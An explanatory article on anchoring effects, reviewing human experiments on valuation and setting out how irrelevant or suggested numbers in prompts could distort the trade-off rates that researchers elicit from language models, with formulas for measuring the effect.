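# Numerical anchors in dilemma prompts and their effect on the trade-offs language models report

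## Exchange rates, anchors and why the two meet

Researchers study what language models value partly by asking them to trade one good against another. A typical question is how many serious injuries a road-safety programme would have to prevent to do as much good as preventing one death. Suppose a model usually answers 30, but usually answers 60 when the prompt also mentions that the planning committee meets in room 340. The irrelevant room number has then doubled the number of injuries the model treats as equivalent to one death. These figures are only an illustration, but psychologists have documented shifts of this kind in people for half a century and call the effect anchoring. Their experiments are the reason to check whether a model's trade-offs shift in the same way.

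An *exchange rate* is the amount of one good that a model treats as equal in value to a given amount of another. A researcher can ask for it directly, which gives a *stated rate*, or calculate a *revealed rate* from the model's choices in a series of trades, such as preventing one death or 10 injuries, one death or 20, and one death or 40. The revealed rate is taken from the *indifference point*, the quantity at which the model is equally likely to accept or refuse the trade. If the model chooses to prevent the injuries in half of all runs when the offer is 40, its revealed rate is 40 injuries per death, even if it answers 60 when asked directly.

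An *anchor* is a number in the prompt, other than the quantities being traded, whose effect on the answer researchers want to test. Room 340 is an *incidental anchor* because the number has no bearing on the question. The result of a dice throw would be another. A *suggested anchor* is presented as a possible answer, as when a user writes "I'd have guessed about 200" or the model first has to say whether the right number is above or below 200. To measure the effect of either kind, researchers need a *control condition*, which is the same question without the anchor.

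### How psychologists found anchoring

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune with numbers from 0 to 100. They asked people whether the number of African nations in the United Nations was greater or less than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate how many there were. The estimates varied significantly with the number on the wheel, although everyone could see that it was random.

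Anchors can shift estimates considerably. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) cites a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman on the length of the Mississippi, which is about 2,320 miles. People who were first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles. When the first question used 2,000 miles instead, the median was 1,500 miles.

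In both experiments, participants have to compare the anchor with the answer, so even the random number from the wheel becomes a suggested anchor. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons of a high with a low anchor. The average difference is 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. But the effect shrinks or disappears when the number appears nearby without any comparison, when it comes from a different dimension (such as a weight before a question about a price), or when it is random. A room number in a prompt meets all three conditions. Judging by the human evidence, it should affect the answer much less than a user's proposal of 200.

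Ariely and his co-authors tested whether anchors affect what people think a thing is worth *to them*, as well as their estimates of facts about rivers. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it, known as their willingness to pay (WTP). A random procedure picked some of the answers for real sales, under rules that made stating an honest maximum the best strategy.

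Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for students in the bottom fifth. Across the six products, students with above-median digits gave values 57 to 107 percent higher than those with below-median digits. But more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

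This combination is the *coherent arbitrariness* of the paper's title. The overall level of a set of valuations depends on something irrelevant, but their order remains sensible. A second experiment shows the pattern more clearly because it used a good with no market price. Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched sound, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. A control group got no such question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound. The averages were 40 cents after the low anchor, 44 cents in the control group and 60 cents after the high one. Every group wanted more for longer sounds, and the ratios between the prices for different durations did not differ significantly between groups. The groups' prices did not converge over nine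 rounds of practice.

They explain this by proposing that a person has no exact price for a bottle of wine, only a range of acceptable ones, perhaps $5 to $30. An offer outside the range is easy to decide. An offer of $25 falls inside it, so the person decides somehow, and that decision then serves as a precedent. If the ordinary wine is worth $25, the better one must be worth more. Consistent with this, when they gave people three anchors in turn (10, 50 and 90 cents, or the reverse), the first anchor still had more influence than the third in the final round.

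One experiment in the paper comes very close to the dilemmas that researchers put to language models, since it leaves money out altogether. Fifty-nine people tasted a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and heard the sound. The experimenters asked half of them whether they would rather drink a medium cup or hear the sound for one minute, and asked the other half the same question with three minutes. Then everyone worked through a list of choices between the drink and ever longer sounds. The longest sound that people still preferred to the drink averaged 82 seconds after the one-minute question and 162 seconds after the three-minute question. In the vocabulary above, this is a revealed rate between two non-monetary things, and a suggested anchor roughly doubled it. (The anchor rose by 120 seconds and the answer by 80; dividing the second by the first gives an anchoring index of about 0.67.)

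An anchor can shift a quantity without visibly shifting a ranking. After a different experiment with the sound, people ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and the anchor had no detectable effect on where they placed it. It also did not significantly change how many people preferred the sound to having a finger squeezed in a vise.

### The dispute over valuations

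Much of economic theory treats choices as evidence of what people really want. That assumption is harder to defend if a social security number can triple what someone will pay for a keyboard. Some economists repeated the experiments and found much smaller effects.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran the annoying-sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using the same sound and the same anchors of 10 and 50 cents. The average price was 19.6 cents after the low anchor and 25.2 cents after the high one. This 29 percent difference, compared with about 50 percent in the original, was not statistically significant (p = 0.253). It also depends on following the original procedure of counting every answer over 100 cents as 101; without that step, the two groups are practically equal. The economists called their experiment small, noted that the original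 data were lost, and did not regard their evidence as conclusive.

Their critics thought even "failure to replicate" was too strong a description. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, pointed out that the range of uncertainty around the new estimate included both zero and effects as large as 0.64 standard deviations. Nearly half of the Bologna answers were 10 cents or less, which left little room for lower prices. Even sound duration, whose effect nobody doubts, changed prices by fewer cents than in the original study. The critics seem right on this point. The replication gives a reason to expect a smaller effect than the first paper reported, but it doesn't establish whether there is any effect.

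In 2012 Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried a close variant of the consumer-product experiment with 78 undergraduates and found no effect for any of six products. Their participants got the anchor from a computer's random draw, came to a laboratory instead of a class, and knew they were in an experiment. Yoon and colleagues tested whether differences like these explained the null result. In their first study, 116 students used either their social security digits or a card from a shuffled deck as the anchor, some in class and some in a laboratory. Every extra dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents, and neither the source of the number nor the setting made a significant difference. In the second study, the researchers told one class that it was doing a class exercise and another that it was in an experiment. The effect was 23 cents per dollar across the two classes, again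 with no significant difference between them. In the third, they gave 216 students a new number for every product and had about half of them first recall what they had paid for similar things. Recalling those prices might have made students rely less on the anchor, but it didn't measurably weaken the effect, which was 26 cents per dollar.

Yoon and colleagues pooled 30 product-level results from their own and earlier work, including the null result, and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and WTP. The 2012 result remains an outlier that their procedural tests do not explain. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and came to a similar view. They found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early reports and larger when the anchor is not random. Their conclusion is easier to believe because Maniadis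 is one of the leading sceptics.

Anchors have less consistent effects outside the laboratory. *Anchoring in Payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) reports 16 field studies with 21,997 participants, using sales in which customers chose how much to pay. The effect was very large at a doughnut stand on the Berkeley campus, where customers paid an average of 44 cents when the offer was "$0.25 or Pay What You Want", $1.04 when the first figure was $1.75, and 66 cents when there was no figure. But when an online media shop showed 3,978 customers a default payment of $8, $20 or $50, the averages were $8.88, $9.89 and $9.88. Among 3,214 customers, defaults of $12 and $15 produced average payments within a few cents of each other.

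The gap between two anchors in percentile rank, meaning how far apart they stand in the distribution of what customers pay, predicted an effect. Payments of $20 and $50 for a bundle of e-books are close by this measure because both are unusually generous. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in the pooled laboratory data. In their first study, $25 and $75 were both high prices for a box of chocolates (91st and 99th percentile), but for a keyboard they spanned most of the range (24th to 91st). The correlation with the anchor was 0.12 for the chocolates and 0.26 for the keyboard. These results fit the idea that people have a band of acceptable values and that an anchor has most influence where they have not already ruled the number out.

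The field studies also had four hypothetical counterparts, with 3,174 participants and no money at stake. Anchoring in these studies was as large and reliable as the older literature had suggested, because people's imagined payments spread over a wider range and very high anchors began to look reasonable. A language model also has no money at stake when it names a number of injuries, so the hypothetical studies are probably the better comparison. But the evidence on incentives is mixed: *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates them with smaller effects, while the meta-analysis of buying and selling prices found no discernible difference.

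### Why a trade-off differs from a factual question

The exchange rate between injuries and deaths is a valuation, so there is no agreed figure for a model to recall and no true value against which a researcher could call 60 an error and 30 accurate. The length of the Mississippi, by contrast, is a fact that a model may well have learned and that anyone can check. Yoon and colleagues make the same distinction for people, who look for the correct answer to a factual question but consult only their own preferences for a valuation, which has no single correct answer.

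Studies of people don't support a general rule that anchors move moral trade-offs more than factual estimates. A replication project across 36 samples found that anchoring on factual questions was even stronger than in the original work, while studies of valuations have given inconsistent results. People may have little idea how long a river is but be fairly sure what they would pay for chocolate. The effect seems to depend on how wide a range of answers the respondent finds acceptable, which needs to be measured for each model and dilemma.

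The lack of a correct answer does change what a test can show. With a factual question, a single bad answer can reveal a problem. With an exchange rate, the researcher has to vary the number in the prompt and see whether the answer changes with it. Checking for consistency is not a substitute. Suppose a model treats 5 amputations or 50 broken legs as equal to one death without an anchor, and gives 10 and 100 with one. Both sets of answers rank the three harms in the same order and imply that one amputation is as bad as ten broken legs. A researcher who saw only one set would find it consistent and might well report it as the model's values. Switching from stated to revealed rates may not avoid the problem either, since the people who weighed vinegar against noise were making choices, one line at a time, and the anchor still affected them.

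## Ways of asking for an exchange rate, and where numbers enter each

Researchers have three common ways to get an exchange rate from a language model. They can ask for it as a number, offer a series of trades and find the point where the model's answer changes, or collect many choices between pairs of outcomes and use them to calculate what each good is worth. All three need numbers in the prompt, because a trade-off is always between amounts of something. But prompts also contain numbers the question doesn't need, and these can act as unintended anchors.

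For the question of how many injuries prevented are worth one death prevented, the numbers divide like this:

| Procedure | Numbers the prompt needs | Numbers it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | The fixed amount (one death) | A range of allowed answers, a sample answer, a first offer |
| Price ladder | The two amounts in the current offer | Other offers from the ladder, including its highest and lowest |
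| Pairwise choice | The amounts in the two options | Past choices shown as examples, further options |

### The open question and the first offer

For an open question, the researcher asks how many injuries prevented would be worth as much as one death prevented, repeats the question in many separate conversations, and takes the median reply as the stated rate. The mean is a poor choice because one reply of 10,000 can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. Economists ask people for their willingness to pay (WTP) in the same way, with some version of "What is the most you would pay?"

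An open-ended question needs the fewest numbers of any format, but it leaves the model free to answer anything from 1 to a million. To narrow the answers, a researcher might ask for a figure between 1 and 1,000, or show a sample reply of "25" so that a program can read the output. Either addition suggests what a normal answer looks like. Asking for a single number and nothing else makes the output just as easy for a program to read.

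A first offer is a yes-or-no question about one particular amount, asked before the open question. Economists have long known that naming an amount first can influence people's later answers. They use *contingent valuation* surveys to put a price on things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river, and some of these surveys are bidding games. The interviewer names a price, raises it after every yes or lowers it after every no, and stops when the answer changes. The final amount tends to stay near whatever price the interviewer named first, an effect called *starting-point bias*.

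*Starting Point Bias in Bidding Games* (1985) discusses two explanations for the bias that Rowe and colleagues had proposed. If the first price is far from what someone would pay, the game takes many rounds, and a tired or annoyed respondent may end it early. Respondents may also take the first price as a hint about what a reasonable payment would be. Fatigue seems an unlikely problem for a language model, but the hint could influence a model just as much as a person.

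Boyle, Bishop and Welsh (1984), in *Starting Point Bias in Contingent Valuation Bidding Games*, found starting point bias in all three valuation surveys they tested, but not in a simulated market. Other surveys have found no bias. Kassahun, Jacobsen and Nicholson (2020), in *Revisiting money and labor for valuing environmental goods and services*, analysed a 2008 survey that asked Ethiopian farming households about paying for reliable irrigation water. Each household first said whether it would vote for a rule that made every user pay a certain amount per year for each unit of land. The researchers randomly assigned each household one of seven amounts between 25 and 70 birr. The household then named the most it would pay. The average maximum rose with the first amount, but the differences were not statistically significant. The first amount also had no significant effect on how many days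 of labour people offered.

Kassahun and his co-authors concluded that there was no starting-point bias, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They had 194 households and seven starting amounts, or about 28 households per group, and the highest amount was less than three times the lowest, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A researcher can avoid first offers with a language model by starting a new conversation for every question, whereas a survey of people would need a new respondent each time.

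### The price ladder

A *price ladder* is a series of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the amount offered or demanded. The researcher might offer to prevent 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 injuries instead of one death, make each offer ten times, and record how often the model accepts. The indifference point will usually lie between two offers, so researchers fit an S-shaped curve called a *logit* to the answers. For a price $t$ that the respondent would have to pay, the curve is

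$$\Pr(\text{yes} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\alpha-\beta t))}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how willing the respondent is to accept at a price of zero, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that willingness falls as the price rises. The probability of accepting is one half when $\alpha = \beta t$, so the indifference point is $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.002$ per dollar, the indifference point is $1,500. If an anchor raised $\alpha$ to 4 without changing $\beta$, it would rise to $2,000.

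*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives a good reason to use this curve for language models, which is that a model that has to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word) picks it by exactly the rule that economists assume in a logit. The model gives every possible token a score, and the odds of "yes" against "no" depend only on the difference between their scores. The formula above also assumes that this difference shrinks in a straight line as the price rises, which the rule doesn't guarantee.

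Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used a ladder to test whether models' valuations make economic sense. They gave a published American survey on water quality to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each prompt told the model to advise a four-person household on how to vote on a policy that would charge it a yearly tax for five years. Nine scenarios combined three kinds of improvement with three regions. The tax ladder had ten levels from $20 to $3,000 a year, and the household had one of three incomes. Each model voted ten times on every combination of scenario, tax and income, for 16,200 votes in total.

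The ladder worked as intended for the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. When the household earned $75,000, the share of yes votes at $3,000 was zero for Sonnet 5 and 8 percent for Terra, averaged over six of the scenarios. The fitted curve puts Sonnet 5's WTP for one improvement to the local watershed at $1,155 a year. The human average was $316, though the comparison is only approximate. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, voted yes in all 600 of its draws on the same six scenarios, so the ladder gives no indifference point for it, meaning a price at which half its votes would be yes. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 percent of the time at $3,000.

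Haiku did give a limit, though, when the question was open-ended. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax worth paying in each of the nine scenarios. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. The household in that round earned $100,000, which should have raised the limits. Haiku's highest median for that household was $1,650, but it later recommended that a household earning $75,000 pay $3,000.

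The study can't show that the $3,000 in the question pulled the answer up through anchoring. The $3,000 was part of the trade itself, and Alexander and Kling never compared the same question with and without an additional number. The gap shows only that the answer depends on the format. A general tendency to say yes would also produce the gap, and they note that they always listed "No" before "Yes" and have not yet tried the reverse. The open answers were also unstable, since letting the model reason before it named a figure multiplied Haiku's by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

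The model needs to see only one price at a time, so the prompt can leave out the top and bottom of the ladder, but they still affect the calculated result. Alexander and Kling's simpler measure of WTP is the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes are yes, so it must be one of the ten amounts they chose. For one improvement, their fitted curve gives Terra a WTP of $3,156, which is higher than any price in the experiment and therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If a researcher runs the whole ladder in a single conversation, the model sees each price after all the earlier ones, so the first offer can again influence its later answers.

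The household's income, another number in these prompts, ought to affect the advice, but its influence was surprisingly strong. Between $35,000 and $75,000, each additional percent of income raised the newest models' WTP by 1.0 to 2.2 percent, while studies of people usually find well under one percent. A model that recommended spending a fixed share of income would produce exactly 1 percent. Alexander and Kling acknowledge that they can't tell from their tests whether a model is using such a rule of thumb or really weighing the scenario.

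*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) used a much finer scale of rewards to measure how much money six models, all since superseded, required before accepting an inconvenience for a user. Each model acted as the user's assistant and accepted or refused offers, such as a partial refund for waiting another 60 minutes before an appointment. The rewards ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, each about 10 percent higher than the one before. The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

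In most cases acceptance switched sharply from no to yes as the reward grew, but some models tended to refuse €10, €100 or €1,000 within a range they otherwise accepted. This pattern was clearest for DeepSeek-V3 when the inconvenience was waiting and for Llama 3.3 70B when it was hunger. Models also turned down free money, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. A logit curve can't represent either pattern, because on such a curve more money is always more acceptable. A ladder of €1, €10, €100 and €1,000 could have sampled mostly these exceptions.

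Small changes in wording also shifted the prices. When the user described the situation in the first person, GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Translating the prompt into Chinese raised Llama's price from €0.96 to more than €1,000. None of these changes added a number, so a sentence containing an anchor could shift a price through its wording alone. If the control condition simply leaves that sentence out, an effect of the wording may be mistaken for an effect of the number.

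### Choices between pairs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, calculated exchange rates without asking models to state them. They wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives saved in a particular country, and asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as the answer. They usually collected ten answers to each prompt and presented every pair in both orders, because a model with no clear preference may keep picking the same letter. In such cases GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Averaging over both orders turns either bias into a 50–50 split.

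They then gave every outcome a *utility*, a number that expresses how much the model prefers it. Since answers vary from one run to the next, they treated each utility as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is then

$$P = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two means, scaled by how much the answers vary, and $\Phi$ turns $z$ into a probability, which is 50 percent when the gap is zero. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the choices.

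This yields separate utilities for 10 lives, 100 lives and so on. To get an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues drew a curve through the utilities of each good:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The intercept $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit, because $\ln 1 = 0$. The slope $a_X$ describes how much utility rises with quantity. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 20 lives adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200.

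Two amounts are worth the same when their utilities are equal. For one death prevented ($D$) and $N$ injuries prevented ($I$), that means $b_D = a_I \ln N + b_I$, and so

$$N = \exp\left(\frac{b_D-b_I}{a_I}\right)$$

If $b_D$ is 1.7 higher than $b_I$ and $a_I$ is 0.5, one death is worth $\exp(3.4)$, or about 30, injuries. For $M$ deaths, the equivalent number of injuries is $M^{a_D/a_I}$ times the number for one death, so the rate per death changes with $M$ unless the two slopes are equal. If $a_D$ is 0.4, for example, ten deaths are worth about 189 injuries, or 19 each. A rate from this method is therefore incomplete without the number of deaths it applies to.

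Now suppose that an anchor raises the utility of preventing deaths by $d$ at every quantity and leaves injuries alone. The new rate is

$$N' = \exp\left(\frac{b_D+d-b_I}{a_I}\right) = N \cdot \exp\left(\frac{d}{a_I}\right)$$

The anchor multiplies the rate by $\exp(d/a_I)$, where $a_I$ is the slope of the *other* good. With $a_I = 0.5$ and $d = 0.35$, the factor is $\exp(0.7)$, or about 2, which raises the rate from 30 to about 60.

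The shift of 0.35 doubles the exchange rate, but it is small on this scale, since the utilities in *Utility Engineering* run from roughly −3 to 3. If the denominator in the probability formula is 1, the model would now choose to prevent the death 64 percent of the time, instead of 50, at the old indifference point of 30 injuries. In ten answers, that is about six choices instead of five, which would be hard to notice.

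The same shift multiplies the rate by 1.4 if the slope $a_I$ is 1 and by almost 6 if $a_I$ is 0.2, so the distortion is largest for goods whose quantity hardly affects the model's choices. A number that raised the utilities of both goods equally would leave the rate unchanged.

The best-known result in the paper is that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. If both curves had a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between their intercepts would produce that ratio. Mazeika and colleagues checked how stable the utilities were by changing the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and in another test by placing the choice after long stretches of unrelated software code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

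This offers limited reassurance about exchange rates, because a correlation shows only whether outcomes keep their order and rough spacing. A shift of 0.35 in one group of outcomes would barely affect it when the whole list spans about six units. Anchors left people's rankings intact in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues also used a fairly loose check on the curves, dropping a good only if its curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve at that limit misses its points by about 0.22. At a slope of 0.5, that error corresponds to a factor of 1.6 for a single quantity.

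Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. This accuracy doesn't rule out anchoring, because a number that appeared in every prompt would affect the held-out choices in the same way as the rest. Zhou and Ackerman also offered the models highly ranked outcomes, such as saving the lives they seemed to value most, as a reward for good essays and translations, but the work did not improve. Utilities like these seem to describe how a model answers a certain kind of question, and it is unclear how much they affect anything else.

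Pairwise choices also work when the options differ in several ways at once. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models choose between hotel rooms in 240 dilemmas. The rooms differed in features such as the view, the cancellation terms and access to the hotel's club, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. A logit model gave each feature a weight, and dividing that weight by the weight on price gave the willingness to pay (WTP) for the feature. For example, if club access adds 3 to a room's score and every HK$1,000 takes away 2, access is worth HK$1,500. A third option would be a mistake in a prompt like this, because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that adding an option clearly worse than another routinely changed the odds between the original two.

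With no information about the user, the value of club access was HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with HK$437 in a study of hotel guests. When Reusens and colleagues added three earlier decisions in which the user had always chosen the more expensive room, the value rose by a factor of 10 for Gemini, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 6.4 for Llama.

The earlier decisions included prices, which may have acted as anchors. But they also showed that this user doesn't mind paying, which an assistant should take into account. Another condition suggests that a description of the user could be enough to raise the figure. It replaced the earlier decisions with a statement that the user was on a business trip, and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. GPT-4o's figure rose to HK$12,730 and Gemini's to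 HK$92,562, although the added text contained no numbers.

A value of HK$92,562 is absurd in a hotel where no room costs more than HK$3,200. It probably comes from dividing by a weight on price that is close to zero. An anchor that only reduced the weight on price would likewise seem to raise the model's WTP for every feature at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which also defines exchange rates as ratios of weights, reports medians because the rates have no upper limit and a skewed distribution.

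As a test of currencies, Reusens and colleagues also converted the prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars, which turned a range of 1,600 to 3,200 into 208 to 416. Every price in the prompt was now 87 percent lower as a number, but the trade was the same. Converted back to Hong Kong dollars, most of the WTP figures were similar to before, though GPT-4o's for club access became more extreme. This isn't a clean test of anchoring, because the currency changed along with the numbers, but it suggests that the models treated the prices as amounts of money and weren't just responding to the size of the numbers.

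## Running an anchor test and calculating the effect

A clean test of anchoring changes one number in the prompt and nothing else. The researcher first writes a dilemma, such as the one about road safety, with only the numbers the trade-off requires. The test needs a set of different dilemmas, which researchers call *items*, because the result from a single dilemma could depend on something peculiar to roads or injuries. Each item needs a control version, a low-anchor version and a high-anchor version.

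### Setting up the comparison

An anchor test starts with the control answers, because the choice of anchors depends on them. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) first had a calibration group of people estimate a set of quantities without anchors. They then set the anchors for each question at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Other people judged whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, then gave their own estimate. Because the anchors were at the same percentiles for every question, Jacowitz and Kahneman could pool results from questions about quite different quantities.

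The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* gives another common rule, which is to place the anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean. This works badly for exchange rates. If five control runs give 50, 100, 100, 200 and 10,000 injuries, the mean is 2,090 and the standard deviation about 4,400, so the low anchor would be a negative number of injuries.

Percentiles can also fail if a model gives the same round number in most runs. When 45 of 50 control answers are 100, the 15th and 85th percentiles may both be 100. It is simpler to multiply the control median by a factor to get the high anchor and divide it by the same factor to get the low one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did something similar with factual questions, multiplying and dividing the true value by 1.5. An exchange rate has no true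 value, so the control median has to take its place.

The high anchor should be the same multiple of the low anchor for every item. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) instead kept the anchors 55 apart in a set of questions about United Nations membership, with pairs ranging from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90. Varying the pairs is a good idea, since a model's training data may include a famous pair from the psychology literature. But 70 is 4.7 times 15 and 90 is 2.6 times 35, so a constant distance would make the test uneven for answers that are ratios.

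The prompt should also state where the anchor came from. Jhang presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source, and calculated the effect separately for each. Subtracting the effect of the random numbers from the effect of the reference figures shows how much the stated source adds to the number's influence. Even the random numbers came with a higher-or-lower question, which makes them suggested anchors. Testing a number that the model never has to compare with anything, such as a room number, requires separate versions of the prompt.

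Adding a sentence about a random-number generator changes the wording as well as the number. To isolate the number's effect, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions, and in the control version replaced the machine's number with a string of X's that took up the same number of tokens. This makes the control prompt read a little oddly. A cautious researcher would also run the plain question, to check whether the sentence itself has an effect.

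Each version of the prompt needs a fresh conversation. But a comparison question is part of the treatment, so it belongs in the same conversation as the question that follows it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) used this arrangement, first asking whether the answer was higher or lower than a number such as 2,500 and then asking for an estimate. Jhang also shuffled the order of the calls, a sensible precaution in case the provider changes the model partway through a test.

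The researcher runs every version of each dilemma many times, takes the median answer for each version, and compares medians within the same dilemma. Comparing the low-anchor answers to one dilemma with the high-anchor answers to another would mix the effect of the anchor with the difference between the dilemmas.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman's *anchoring index* divides the difference between the two median answers by the difference between the two anchors:

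$$\text{AI} = \frac{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}}-A_{\text{low}}}$$

$R$ is the median answer and $A$ is the anchor. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. For the Mississippi question, the index is (1,500 − 300)/(2,000 − 70), or 0.62.

Here is an invented example for the road-safety dilemma. Without an anchor, the model's median answer is 100 injuries per death. With an anchor of 20 the median falls to 60, and with an anchor of 500 it rises to 180. The index is

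$$\frac{180-60}{500-20} = \frac{120}{480} = 0.25$$

Exchange rates are ratios, though, and differences between ratios can mislead. Going from 20 to 100 injuries per death is a fivefold change, and so is going from 100 to 500, but the second step is five times as long when measured in injuries. Taking logarithms makes equal ratios count as equal distances:

$$\text{AI}_{\log} = \frac{\ln R_{\text{high}}-\ln R_{\text{low}}}{\ln A_{\text{high}}-\ln A_{\text{low}}} = \frac{\ln(180/60)}{\ln(500/20)} = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 25} = 0.34$$

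Jhang defined the index in this form and calculated it for each item. Multiplying the anchor by k multiplies the answer by k raised to the power of the index. If the index is 0.34, doubling the anchor raises the answer by about 27 percent.

The choice of formula matters more when the researcher looks at each anchor separately. For the low anchor, the effect is the shift away from the control median divided by the distance between that median and the anchor. In logarithms, that is $\ln(60/100)/\ln(20/100)$, or 0.32. The same calculation works for the high anchor.

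| Comparison in the invented example | Linear index | Log index |
|---|---|---|
| Low anchor with high anchor | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Control with low anchor (20) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Control with high anchor (500) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The linear index depends on which way round the exchange rate is expressed. In injuries per death, it gives the low anchor two and a half times as much influence as the high one. If the researcher expresses the same answers as deaths per injury, the anchors become 1/20 and 1/500, the control answer becomes 1/100, and the linear index is 0.17 for the anchor of 20 and 0.56 for the anchor of 500. The high anchor now appears to have more influence. The log index is the same either way, which is the best reason to use it for exchange rates.

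It is still useful to calculate the two sides separately, because real effects can be lopsided. Owusu and colleagues measured how far each anchor moved the average answer, as a share of the range of the answer options. The low anchor moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by 14 percent of the range and the high anchor moved it by 20 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 6 percent and 2 percent. A single index would have shown only that Qwen was more susceptible. The matched control also matters most when the sides are calculated separately. Any effect of the anchor sentence's wording should largely cancel out when a researcher compares a high anchor with a low one, because both prompts contain the same sentence, but it doesn't cancel out when the comparison is with a plain question.

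The index is more precise when the anchors are farther apart. With Jhang's factor of 1.5 in each direction, the high anchor is only 2.25 times the low one. If the true medians were both 100 but chance raised the high-anchor median to 110, the log index would be 0.12. With anchors of 20 and 500, the same difference would give an index of 0.03. But very distant anchors may have less influence because they look absurd. In the field studies, for example, it was doubtful whether very high suggested payments had an effect. Testing each item with two or three distances would show whether the index depends on the distance.

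You can't take the logarithm of zero, or of the answer that no number of injuries could match a death. A median can include these "no number" answers by ranking them above every number, provided that they make up less than half of the replies. If they make up more, there is no finite exchange rate to compare, and the share of such replies is the result to report.

### Anchors in yes-or-no ladders

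On a price ladder the model never names a number, so the anchor's effect has to come from its choices. Suppose the model can accept or refuse an offer to prevent $N$ injuries instead of one death, and the prompt also contains an anchor $A$. The researcher fits the curve

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept}) = \alpha + \beta\ln N + \gamma\ln A$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, and it is zero when the model is equally likely to accept or refuse. The coefficient $\beta$ should be positive, because preventing more injuries makes the offer better. If a higher anchor makes the model hold out for more injuries, $\gamma$ is negative. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for $N$ gives the indifference point:

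$$N^* = e^{-\alpha/\beta}\,A^{-\gamma/\beta}$$

The indifference point is therefore proportional to the anchor raised to the power $-\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $\gamma = -0.45$, the power is 0.30. Raising the anchor from 20 to 500, a 25-fold increase, multiplies the indifference point by $25^{0.30}$, or about 2.63. If the model was indifferent at 60 injuries with the low anchor, it is indifferent at about 158 with the high one.

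This power is the log anchoring index for a revealed rate, so it can be compared with the index from an open question. An index of 0.34 for stated rates and 0.30 for revealed rates would suggest that asking for choices instead of numbers did little to reduce anchoring.

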